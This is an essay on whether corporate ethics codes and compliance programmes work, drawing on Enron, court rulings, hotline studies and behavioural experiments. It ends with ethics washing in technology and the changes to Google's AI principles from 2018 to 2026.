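Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had a 64-page code of ethics with a foreword by its chairman, Kenneth Lay. The code barred employees from having a financial interest in a business that dealt with Enron, unless the chairman decided that the interest would not harm the company.

In 1999 Enron's finance director, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run private partnerships that would buy assets from Enron and trade with it, which would put him on both sides of each deal. The board approved the arrangement twice that year, setting aside the conflict-of-interest rule for the officer for whom it mattered most. The directors asked other executives to review the deals, but a board committee reported in 2002 that the reviews had been inadequate. It found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships, which had also helped Enron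 to hide losses from investors.

Sorting the rules by whose interests they protect helps explain how Enron's directors could excuse someone from the conflict-of-interest rule with little sense of breaking their own code. That rule protects the company, and the board speaks for the company, so it can waive the rule much as a lender can forgive a debt. But shareholders, lenders and employees with pensions in Enron shares were also relying on the rule, and nobody asked for their consent. A board has no right, however, to waive a duty owed to outsiders.

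Readers of a code can check who may grant exceptions, to whom, and whether anyone outside the company is told. American listed companies must now publish waivers for their top officers, but a board aware of Enron's example can still write rules so loose that it never needs to grant one.

### Whether investors can rely on a code

Companies' lawyers have told American courts not to read too much into codes of ethics. Mark Hurd, the chief executive and chairman of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports and hidden a personal relationship with a contractor. *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (Justia, 2017) addresses whether shareholders could sue for securities fraud when a chief executive broke the code after publicly promoting the company's high ethical standards.

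The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the shareholders. To win, shareholders must show that the company made a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. According to The D&O Diary (2017), a blog on directors' liability, the judges held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", so nobody could objectively verify the company's statements about it. The judges also feared that ruling for the shareholders would turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

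Two years later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019, summarised by Justia). Cigna, a health insurer, had stressed in its code of ethics the importance of obeying the law and acting with integrity. In 2016 the US government stopped it from enrolling new members in its Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures, and an investor sued. The judges called the code a textbook example of "puffery", the legal term for vague boasts that no reasonable buyer takes as fact. They described the lawsuit as a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud", according to the law firm Proskauer.

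Later cases show where the line may lie. Signet, a jewellery company, said in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined employees for misconduct, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*. Investors sued, pointing to allegations by female employees of widespread sexual harassment and discrimination. Signet argued that the Cigna ruling defeated the claim, but the court refused to dismiss it in *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (2019). Signet eventually settled for $240 million, according to an article on such lawsuits by Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, though the settlement also covered claims about its lending to customers.

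These rulings suggest reading a code by asking whether anyone could prove each sentence false. A single manager who trades promotions for sex would disprove "We make promotions solely on merit", but almost no scandal would disprove "We act with integrity". Directors and reporters shouldn't count a sentence as evidence if the company could persuade a judge that no reasonable investor would believe it.

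The rulings concern investors who claim that a company deceived them, so a company can still dismiss an employee for breaking a code that its shareholders can't sue on. But the rulings give lawyers a reason to keep the ethical parts vague. A promise to "respect communities" carries very little risk for a company because it is much harder to check than a promise to villagers that no lorries will run after midnight.

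### What people report

Hotline records show which parts of a programme employees use. In NAVEX's 2025 data, 47.8% of reports concerned workplace conduct, which includes harassment, discrimination, pay and rudeness. At the median organisation, the share was 52.9%. Bribery made up 0.45% of all reports, the environment 0.16% and human rights 0.14%.

Personnel matters make up a large share of reports, and they include serious wrongs such as harassment by a manager, which is usually unlawful. Reports also concern outsiders' interests more often than the smallest categories suggest. Reports about data privacy were 5.3% of the total, and NAVEX files complaints about the care of hospital patients under a broad heading for other matters of business integrity.

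NAVEX sorts hotline reports into 24 types, none of them for conduct that harms someone but is lawful and within policy. A dispatcher's report about the night lorries in the village would probably go under "Environment" or "Other", which has also included complaints about office snacks and feral cats in a car park. Most people who use hotlines are employees, and outsiders made about 10% of the reports in which NAVEX could identify the reporter's relationship to the company.

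Few hotline reports may mean that little is wrong, or that people don't trust the hotline or can't reach it. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, so receiving many reports is no cause for alarm.

### Soltes's test

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether hotlines work by sending four different inquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About a tenth did not respond in a timely manner.

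An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), explains the method. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized American ones. Over two months, he sent the inquiries anonymously through web forms or email, asking about bribery, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. He gave each company two weeks to reply and provided no further details if asked.

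Some of the obstacles defeated the purpose of the hotline. One company's "anonymous" address accepted email only from identifiable company accounts. At another, an employee told a caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. In their codes, 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reporting, and companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do so.

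More than 90% of the companies responded in time. Soltes concluded that companies ignore hotline reports less often than is commonly claimed. His test covered large American companies, which can afford proper compliance departments, so smaller ones may do worse. It also measured only the first reply, and a company that answers promptly may still investigate badly.

The bribery inquiry came closest to an ethical question. A city councillor asked to use the company's car park for his child's school, and he might later vote on zoning decisions that affected the company. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer, split almost evenly between approving and refusing. One ethics office saw no objection, because lending the car park would make the company a good steward to the community. Another refused because its bribery and lobbying policies prohibited it. A third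 approved after considering how zoning decisions are made, but added that the councillor should stay out of any vote that concerned the company.

The third answer came closest to addressing whether the favour would corrupt a public decision. The refusal may well have been the safer advice, but it was based on the company's policies. Neither the number of reports a hotline receives nor the time it takes to close them would show how these offices differ.

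Soltes suggested that the FBI test a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for it. A director can test it without waiting for an investigation, and might ask about something lawful, such as the Christmas night runs, to see whether the office has any answer beyond the policy.

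## Rule-based and values-based programmes: what the studies found

A rule-based programme uses rules, monitoring and punishment to prevent violations of law, while a values-based programme relies on stated values, fair treatment and employees' judgement, with the law as a minimum. An ethics office that can answer only by quoting company policy usually belongs to a rule-based programme. The Sentencing Commission's advisers wrote in 2003 that they knew of no evidence that companies' programmes worked, though a few researchers had by then compared the two kinds. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and some from experiments that gave people a chance to cheat.

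### Paine's two strategies

Lynn Sharp Paine distinguished compliance strategies from integrity strategies in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1994). In a compliance strategy, lawyers lead the programme and aim to prevent crime. They teach employees the rules, limit their discretion, audit them and punish offenders. In an integrity strategy, managers lead with help from lawyers and aim to make responsible conduct normal. They still require employees to obey the law, but they also say what the company stands for and check whether its pay and targets encourage employees to act against those values.

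One of Paine's cases was the American retailer Sears. In 1992 customers and officials in many states accused its car repair centres of selling unnecessary parts and repairs. Managers had set sales quotas and paid commission to the staff who advised customers. Nobody had told the staff to cheat, and a clearer rule against cheating would probably have done little while the quotas stayed in place. Paine's cases illustrate her idea well, but she chose them for that purpose, so they don't show how often either strategy works.

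Paine returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of the *Research handbook on organisational integrity* (2024). She considers the distinction still valid, "though not as widely understood as it should be". She also discusses the role of boards, which the 1994 article left out, and now thinks their ordinary decisions are fundamental to whether a company can act with integrity. For example, a board makes such a decision when it approves a sales target that nobody can meet honestly, even if it does not discuss ethics.

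### What employees report

Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, asked more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at all levels of six large American companies what they thought their company's programme was for. They sorted the answers into four purposes: encouraging shared values, preventing and punishing violations, keeping good relations with customers and other outsiders, and protecting top management from blame (method described in Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017, *Regulating for ethical culture*).

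The researchers then compared these answers with seven results that a company might want from its programme. Employees said how often in the past year they had seen each of 32 kinds of misconduct, such as lying to customers or padding expenses. They also said whether people at the company noticed ethical problems, asked for advice, gave managers bad news and reported violations. Finally, they said whether the programme led to better decisions and whether they felt attached to the company because of its values.

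Programmes that employees saw as based on values had the best results on all seven outcomes. Those that employees saw as focused on violations or on outside parties also helped, but less. Where employees thought the programme existed to protect top management, they saw more misconduct, were less aware of ethical issues and were less likely to ask for advice.

These are strong patterns in a large sample, but the same people described both the programme and its results, at a single point in time. Employees who dislike their bosses may be more likely both to say the programme exists to protect management and to remember misconduct. The misconduct may also have come first, since employees who see their company cover up a scandal learn that the programme protects management.

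*Modeling the Message* (Killingsworth, 2012), a compliance lawyer's review of the research, reports that Treviño's team also measured nine features of company culture, such as fair treatment and leaders' commitment to ethics. Each was associated with better results on all seven measures, and together they had more influence than the kind of programme. A haulage company that rewrites its code around values but still gives the newest drivers all the worst shifts should therefore expect little improvement.

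Gary Weaver and Linda Treviño surveyed employees at one large financial services company for *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999). Employees who thought the company's ethics programme was about values scored better on seven outcomes, and those who thought it was about compliance scored better on four. Seeing it as both was linked to willingness to report misconduct. But the study compared different perceptions of the same programme, so it offers limited evidence about what would happen if the company replaced one programme with another.

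### Why people follow company rules

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader studied what makes employees follow rules. According to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*, which summarises their 2005 article, they surveyed 540 employees of a multinational bank and then 4,430 employees across the United States. They asked how likely the company was to catch rule-breakers and what the penalties and rewards were. They also asked whether employees thought the company had a right to be obeyed, which Tyler calls legitimacy, and whether its values matched their own.

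Employees' answers about penalties and rewards helped to predict who followed the rules, but their answers about legitimacy and shared values predicted it better. The second survey also had 831 supervisors rate their employees' conduct, so the result doesn't depend only on self-reports. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, adds that these values were especially important for voluntary obedience, when nobody is watching. He traces them mainly to whether employees think the company makes decisions by fair procedures.

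Killingsworth summarises Tyler's work as showing that over 80% of compliance choices come from employees' own sense of right and of the company's authority, and under 20% from fear or reward. But researchers can't observe choices through a questionnaire. Percentages like these also usually divide up only the variation between people that researchers could explain, and much may remain unexplained.

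Tyler's findings are about obedience to company rules, which is not the same as ethics. He leaves aside companies whose leaders encourage rule-breaking for their own profit. In such a company, employees who respect their managers may be more willing to take part in the wrongdoing. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi similarly note that where cheating customers is normal, going along with it can seem to insiders like a moral duty. Treviño's team found in 1999 that a culture of unquestioning obedience was among the most harmful factors. Fair procedures are good in themselves, but a company that uses them to win trust still has to deserve that trust.

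### Honesty at a newspaper stand

Experiments avoid some of the problems with questionnaires because the researcher decides who receives which message and can measure what people do. For *Honesty on the Streets*, Pruckner and Sausgruber (2009) worked with an Austrian publisher that sold a tabloid from unattended stands. Customers were supposed to put 60 cents in a locked box but could take a paper and pay less or nothing. The publisher had not monitored payments since the early 1980s.

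The researchers put a single newspaper and one of three messages on each stand, then checked every 40 to 60 minutes whether the paper was gone and how much money was in the box. All three messages gave the price. One added "Stealing a paper is illegal", and another added "Thank you for being honest".

| Message | Papers taken | Customers who paid anything | Average payment by those who paid | Average for every paper taken |
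|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 40 | 13 | €0.16 | €0.05 |
| Price and legal reminder | 39 | 13 | €0.15 | €0.05 |
| Price and moral reminder | 41 | 15 | €0.38 | €0.14 |

The legal reminder had no effect. The moral reminder, which thanked customers for their honesty, more than doubled what paying customers put in the box but did not significantly increase the number who paid. Even with this reminder, the publisher lost more than three-quarters of the price on the average newspaper. A company whose biggest risk is a few determined thieves is therefore unlikely to reform them with a values statement.

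The comparison depends on only 41 payments, so the exact amounts could easily have come out differently. *Honesty on the Streets* (2013), the journal version, reports additional evidence that the moral message kept working when it stayed up longer, and even after it was taken down. Also, nobody was checking whether people obeyed the legal message, so a compliance officer can learn something from the result about rules a company never enforces, but much less about rules that auditors check.

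### When somebody might check

Warnings do better when people think they may be caught. In *Honesty Nudges*, Le Maux and Necker (2023) had 1,744 online participants guess which of six letters a virtual wheel would land on. Each had ten tries and earned 20 cents for every guess they reported as correct. On average they reported around four correct guesses, compared with fewer than two expected by chance.

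A reminder to be honest cut the number of reported wins by 13% when it came before the first round and by 21% when it came before the sixth. A reminder that also warned that the researchers would compare reports with the number of wins expected by chance cut it by 27% and 31%, respectively. The added warning told participants that their answers could reveal cheating, but did not change what they could earn. Most of its extra effect came from people who had probably cheated in earlier rounds.

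Tax offices have run similar tests on a much larger scale. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) pooled around 70 randomised trials. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without prompting, and a simple reminder raised the share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to taxpayers' sense of duty to the reminder raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a deterrent warning instead raised it by another 3.2.

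Taxpayers deal with their tax office a few times a year and have no boss there whose fairness they can judge every day, so the figures may not apply to employees. They are still a useful check on the idea that values always work better than enforcement. Letters about penalties come from an office that can audit the reader, a power the newspaper publisher had given up using.

Treviño, Haidt and Filabi recommend programmes that rest mainly on values, backed by accountability and discipline for people who break the rules. The experiments fit that advice reasonably well, but they fit less well with the Institute for PR's suggestion that managers should reduce or eliminate monitoring. Killingsworth, who favours values, thinks that 3% or 4% of any large group act largely without a conscience. In a company with 10,000 employees, that would be 300 to 400 people, some of whom might be in a position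 to commit fraud, for example by approving false invoices.

### How a weak penalty can backfire

Monitoring and penalties can also do harm, especially when they are weak. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick had people play managers of polluting factories that had agreed to cut their emissions. Some faced a small risk of a small fine for breaking the agreement, and others faced no fine. Those who faced the fine kept to the agreement less often and were more likely to see the matter as a business decision, while the others tended to see it as an ethical one.

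Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the result by arguing that a penalty first affects what kind of decision people think they are making. If they see it as a business decision, they compare the fine with the gain from breaking the agreement, so a small fine does not deter them, though one large enough to outweigh the gain still can. The worst choice for the polluting factories was therefore a penalty large enough to make people calculate but too small to outweigh the gain.

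Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar effect outside the laboratory, where fining parents for lateness at day-care centres roughly doubled it. They recorded lateness at ten centres for several weeks, then introduced the fine at six. Lateness did not rise in the same way at the other four, so the season or the traffic probably does not explain the increase.

Killingsworth sees a similar risk in programmes that dwell on punishment, because employees may start to weigh the penalty against what they gain by breaking the rule. If the haulage company docks drivers €10 for each missed rest break and pays €50 for an early delivery, drivers will soon conclude that early delivery matters more to the company than rest breaks.

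The type of rule probably matters too. Killingsworth describes research by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel on what makes people report violations. When people found an offence morally repugnant, they were likely to report it whatever the incentive. When they did not, rewards and penalties made a substantial difference. On that evidence, a company may need incentives mainly for technical duties, such as filing a form on time, and can rely more on employees' consciences to report a colleague who cheats a customer. It can also explain the purpose of the technical duties.

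### A change in an exam

The strongest evidence that teaching can change conduct at work comes from American investment advisers. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), by Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of a qualifying exam. In 2010 the examiners had cut the share of questions on rules and ethics and added more technical material. Advisers who had taken the version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. According to Phys.org's *Study offers first large-sample evidence of the effect of ethics training*, Kowaleski's study was the first of its size on rules and ethics training in the financial sector.

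The researchers used records of misconduct, so they did not have to rely on advisers' own accounts. Advisers also had little say in which version of the exam they took, apart from choosing when to sit it. The researchers found signs that the older exam had shaped advisers' ideas of acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge of particular rules. Advisers who had passed it were also more likely to leave firms during scandals.

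The exam put rules and ethics in the same section, so the result can't show whether a course on values would work better than one on law. It is better evidence against the view that training is useless. The result may also apply more to people at the start of their careers, who study hard for an exam they need to pass, than to a fifty-year-old manager who clicks through an annual module.

### Two results that failed

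Compliance trainers have sometimes relied on findings that later proved unreliable. Killingsworth opens his case for values with an experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely on students who marked their own maths tests. When cheating was impossible, students averaged four correct answers. When they could cheat safely, they claimed seven. If they had first tried to list the Ten Commandments, the average fell back to four. Killingsworth infers that companies might get a similar effect by surrounding employees with reminders of their values.

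Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories in 2018 and did not find the effect. Le Maux and Necker count the original experiment as one of two studies in this field that others could not replicate with larger samples. Le Maux and Necker's own moral reminder worked, so the failure doesn't show that such reminders are useless. But it is a good reason to distrust a dramatic result from a small group of students, and some of the same caution applies to the newspaper experiment.

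The second failed finding comes from a 2012 paper, which reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a promise of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. Some organisations moved the signature line. In 2020, Ariella Kristal and colleagues, a team that included the original researchers, tested the idea again and found that the position made no difference. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next year, after other researchers showed that the data from its field experiment on car insurance customers were fabricated. A company whose employees sign a declaration of honesty each year can prove that they made the promise, but it has little reason to think that the position of the signature makes them more honest.

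### Cosmetic compliance

Some critics doubt that most companies are trying to change conduct. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that courts and regulators reward companies for having codes, training and reporting systems, but can't easily tell whether these prevent crime. Companies therefore have reason to buy whatever looks convincing at the lowest cost, and the lawyers and consultants who sell programmes benefit from the demand. The public may then bear the expense of programmes that don't work and also be harmed by misconduct that lighter penalties fail to deter.

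In 1999, William Laufer of the University of Pennsylvania compared compliance programmes to insurance. A driver with full insurance may take less care, and so may senior managers who feel that a programme protects them from prosecution. If something goes wrong, they can point to the rules and blame a junior employee. Treviño's survey partly supports this worry, since the harmful programmes were those that employees thought existed to protect top management.

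In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related process in American civil rights law. The law forbade discrimination but said little about what employers had to do to avoid it. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman called these "symbolic structures". She and her colleagues later found that federal judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to define what compliance meant.

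In a 2002 study, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers asked large American companies about their ethics programmes, using the sentencing guidelines as a model, and compared the answers with records of workplace safety violations. Companies with fuller programmes did not have fewer violations, and the researchers saw some signs that the programmes were window dressing.

This result is a serious challenge because it does not depend on what employees think, but it has weaknesses. A company may build a programme after inspectors have caught it, so programmes and violations could appear together even if the programmes help. Inspectors also visit some industries far more than others. And a programme about bribery and expenses may do nothing to protect a worker on a badly guarded machine, which would be a fault in the programme's scope more than in the idea of having one.

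Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran surveyed 254 of the largest American companies and concluded that most of those with formal ethics programmes were only "going through the motions", according to Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*. Management Issues' *Organisational culture the key to improving workplace ethics* (2005) reported that in the 2005 National Business Ethics Survey, more American employees knew about their companies' programmes than before, but conduct had stayed the same or got worse. Of the employees surveyed, 52% had seen some misconduct in the past year.

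Laufer later tested the charge with Danielle Warren and Joseph Gaspar in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (2014), which followed employees at a bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour and had stronger intentions to behave well. Comparing one bank with its own past can't rule out other causes, such as a new manager or a change in the market. If the training did cause the improvement, the effect lasted much longer than a sceptic would expect.

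The bank's employees also came to rate the company's stated values as more important, but that gain faded after the second year while the better conduct continued. The researchers concluded that the values were probably not what sustained it, which counts against the view that a programme works by instilling values. The session may have taught people what their colleagues would tolerate, or how to raise a problem, and they may have kept using this after the stated values became less important to them.

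Programmes may also matter more in some companies than in others. Tenbrunsel and her colleagues surveyed 974 employees of private companies for a 2014 paper, which Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* summarises. Formal measures such as training and advice lines were associated with less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. They added little where colleagues and bosses already behaved well. If that is right, averages across many companies will understate what a programme can do where that pressure is strong and overstate what it can do elsewhere.

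### What to measure

Company reports on ethics programmes are full of figures that are easy to collect. A compliance office can report that 98% of employees finished the course and 99% signed the code, but both figures could be just as high if the course had no effect. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi write that it does not work to have compliance officers note which parts of a programme exist, or to add a couple of broad ethics questions to the annual staff survey. Many companies that assess their culture do no more than that.

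| Figure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who finished the training | They opened the course and passed its test | Whether anyone acts differently |
| Share of staff who signed the code | The company can prove they received it | Whether they read it or agree with it |
| Number of hotline reports | How much people use the hotline | Whether a rise means more misconduct or more trust |
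| Share of employees who saw misconduct, and of those who reported it | How common visible misconduct is and whether people speak up | Misconduct that nobody saw |
| Results of random checks on a rule | How often people break that rule | Harm that no rule covers |

Survey answers depend on how the company asks. People are more honest about misconduct they have seen than about their own, and they answer more freely if they trust that nobody can trace the answers. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi therefore recommend that an outside body collect the answers and report them by department without naming anyone. A company should survey all levels, because senior managers usually have a more favourable view of its ethics than the people below them.

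Regulators would like to see the results of companies' culture surveys, but that would give companies a reason to influence the answers and employees a reason to keep quiet. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi suggest that regulators require companies to study their own culture, without dictating what it should be, and that each industry set up an independent body to run the surveys. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on companies acting on bad results that regulators may not see.

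*State of Ethics in Large Companies*, from ECI, a membership organisation for ethics and compliance, reports that 33% of employees saw misconduct at very large companies with effective programmes, against more than 62% at those without. But an effective programme is one that already works, so finding less misconduct at these companies comes close to repeating the definition. The difference may also arise because companies that treat their staff well have both better programmes and less misconduct.

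A company can do better by testing its own programme. Suppose the haulage company wants to know whether a new course stops drivers from falsifying their rest records. It draws lots to choose 20 of its 40 depots to take the course in January, and the others wait until July. In June, auditors check a random sample of rest records from every depot against fuel receipts and road tolls.

If the share of false records fell from 6% to 3% where drivers took the course, and from 6% to 5% where they didn't, the best estimate is that the course cut it by two percentage points. The share would probably have fallen by the other point anyway, perhaps because the company had also hired more drivers. With only 40 depots, chance could explain some of the difference, so the company should repeat the checks before it spends more. The test takes little extra work, since few companies can train everybody on the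 same day.

The same method works for pay. Alison Taylor, then the head of Ethical Systems, said in *It's Time to Question Everything About Best-Practice Compliance* (Ethical Systems, 2020) that badly designed targets are the biggest risk factor for unethical conduct in many organisations. Employees told both to obey the code and to hit a punishing target will usually put the target first, because their own boss set it. The haulage company could drop the early-delivery bonus at some depots and compare their rest records with those of the other depots. If the bonus turned out to matter more than the course, the compliance office would learn that another department controls its most effective tool.

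All of these tests measure whether people break rules, so a company could pass them and still send 200 lorries through the village every night. To learn about such problems, it has to ask people whom the rules don't protect, such as the residents along the road and the drivers who get the Christmas shifts. It could also add one question to the anonymous staff survey: in the past year, did you do anything for the company that was allowed but that you thought was wrong? A hotline would have no category for these cases, because no rule was broken.

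## When technology companies offer ethics statements in place of law

A haulage company's ethics office can easily mistake obeying detailed laws on brakes, driving hours and bribery for behaving well. Technology companies have often made the opposite mistake of treating ethics statements as a substitute for law. In the late 2010s few countries had laws specifically about artificial intelligence, although privacy and discrimination law already applied to it, and many companies published their own ethical principles. Some people in the industry then treated these principles as a reason not to legislate. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) report in *Owning Ethics* that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away.

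A law binds a company's competitors as well, somebody outside the company enforces it, and the company can't repeal it when it becomes expensive. An ethics statement lacks these strengths, but a company can adopt one within a week, and it can cover conduct that no legislature has thought about yet.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics statements or boards to look responsible or to ward off binding law. Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics had become the easy option for companies and governments that were unwilling to regulate. He thought company ethics could be taken seriously if it met six conditions. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, and explain how it reaches its decisions. It should keep to a stable list of standards and justify its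 choice of them. It should not let ethics replace human rights, and it should explain what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi described five related abuses in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). The examples below are invented and concern a company that sells software for screening job applicants.

| Abuse | What the company does | Example |
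|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Chooses principles that fit what it already does | It adopts principles that mention accuracy but not explanations, because its software can't explain its scores |
| Bluewashing | Makes misleading claims or superficial gestures to look more ethical than it is | It advertises an ethics board that has never seen the software |
| Ethics lobbying | Uses ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation | It tells legislators that its principles make compulsory audits unnecessary |
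| Ethics dumping | Moves work that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker protection | It tries out new versions on applicants in a country where they can't complain |
| Ethics shirking | Does less where it expects less in return | It checks the results for large customers and hardly ever for small ones |

Ethics lobbying is the abuse in which a company offers an ethics statement in place of law. The other abuses could happen even in a country with excellent AI laws. Ethics lobbying is hard to prove, because a company may sincerely believe in its principles and also think that a proposed law is badly drafted. It helps to look at laws that would require what the company has already promised. A company that actually tests its software for bias loses little if a law makes the tests compulsory, so if it opposes the law, it should be able to say which part would do harm.

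Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that some critics of ethics washing had gone too far and started to treat ethics itself as a public relations exercise, or as a rival to democratic politics. She called this "ethics bashing". In her view, these critics and the companies they criticise both mistake ethics for something a company has, such as a board or a list of principles. Moral philosophy is a way of reasoning about what to do, and people need it to decide which laws to pass as well as to judge companies.

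Her reply is convincing as a defence of philosophy, since anyone who calls a company's ethics board a sham because it can't protect job applicants is already making a moral argument. It is a weaker defence of the boards themselves, and most of the criticism from Wagner and others was about the boards.

### Google's principles of 2018

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, as Digital Trends reported, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI, which Google described as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He also listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy, including weapons.

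The principles had some effect. That October Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also held back from selling general-purpose facial recognition. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, but that figure measures only attendance.

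In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on applying the principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to another member, the head of a drone company. One member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Floridi, who was also a member, published his list of abuses the following month.

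The council was supposed to meet four times that year and could only give advice. Google alone set it up and closed it, so it could never have provided the independent oversight that Wagner asked for, whatever the merits of the objections to its members. In both 2018 and 2019, pressure from employees led Google to reverse its decisions.

### The revision of 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles. The new version, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". It contains no list of things Google will not build.

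| Subject | June 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
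| Benefits and risks | Google will proceed where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks | Nearly the same |
| People affected | They will have opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Google will have feedback mechanisms |

The row on international law shows how much the change in wording matters. In 2018 Google ruled out projects that broke principles of international law, so an employee could point to the rule and ask for such a project to stop. Now the employee would have to argue that the oversight wasn't "appropriate", and Google decides what is appropriate. The 2018 wording had gaps too. Google didn't define the accepted norms on surveillance, and it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

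Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gives several reasons for it. AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and a global competition for leadership in AI was under way. Google thought that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

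These are serious reasons, some of which many people who dislike the revision would accept. One company's refusal also achieves little if another takes the work. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took it over, and it has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. Only a rule that binds every company would settle the matter.

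The way Google made the change is harder to defend. Its post presents the three new headings without mentioning that it had dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance, an omission that Senator Markey's office (2025) criticised in a letter to Google. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the revision came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since Google may have been planning the change for months.

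Nobody outside Google had to agree to any of this. The American rules that make listed companies publish waivers from their codes of ethics don't cover promises about AI. A government that wanted to drop a ban on some use of AI, such as one of those in the European Union's AI Act, would have to go through a legislature, where opponents could speak and vote against it.

### What the old pledge might have prevented

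In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

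The 2018 pledge might not have prevented this contract. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Google could have argued that injuring people is not its principal purpose. But the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation". If officers used Gemini to choose targets, they would arguably be implementing it to help injure people, and Google would have needed some way to find out and some right to stop them. Had the pledge still been in place, employees could at least have quoted it to demand an answer on that point, but Google removed it in February 2025.

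The employees also had less power than in 2018. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 number. A former employee who resigned over Maven told her that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made people more cautious. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

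Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal, then resigned and published his account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July. He reports that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant that the company still weighs benefits against risks, which is true. But the text of the principles has changed, and employees can hold a company only to its text.

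### What ethics staff do

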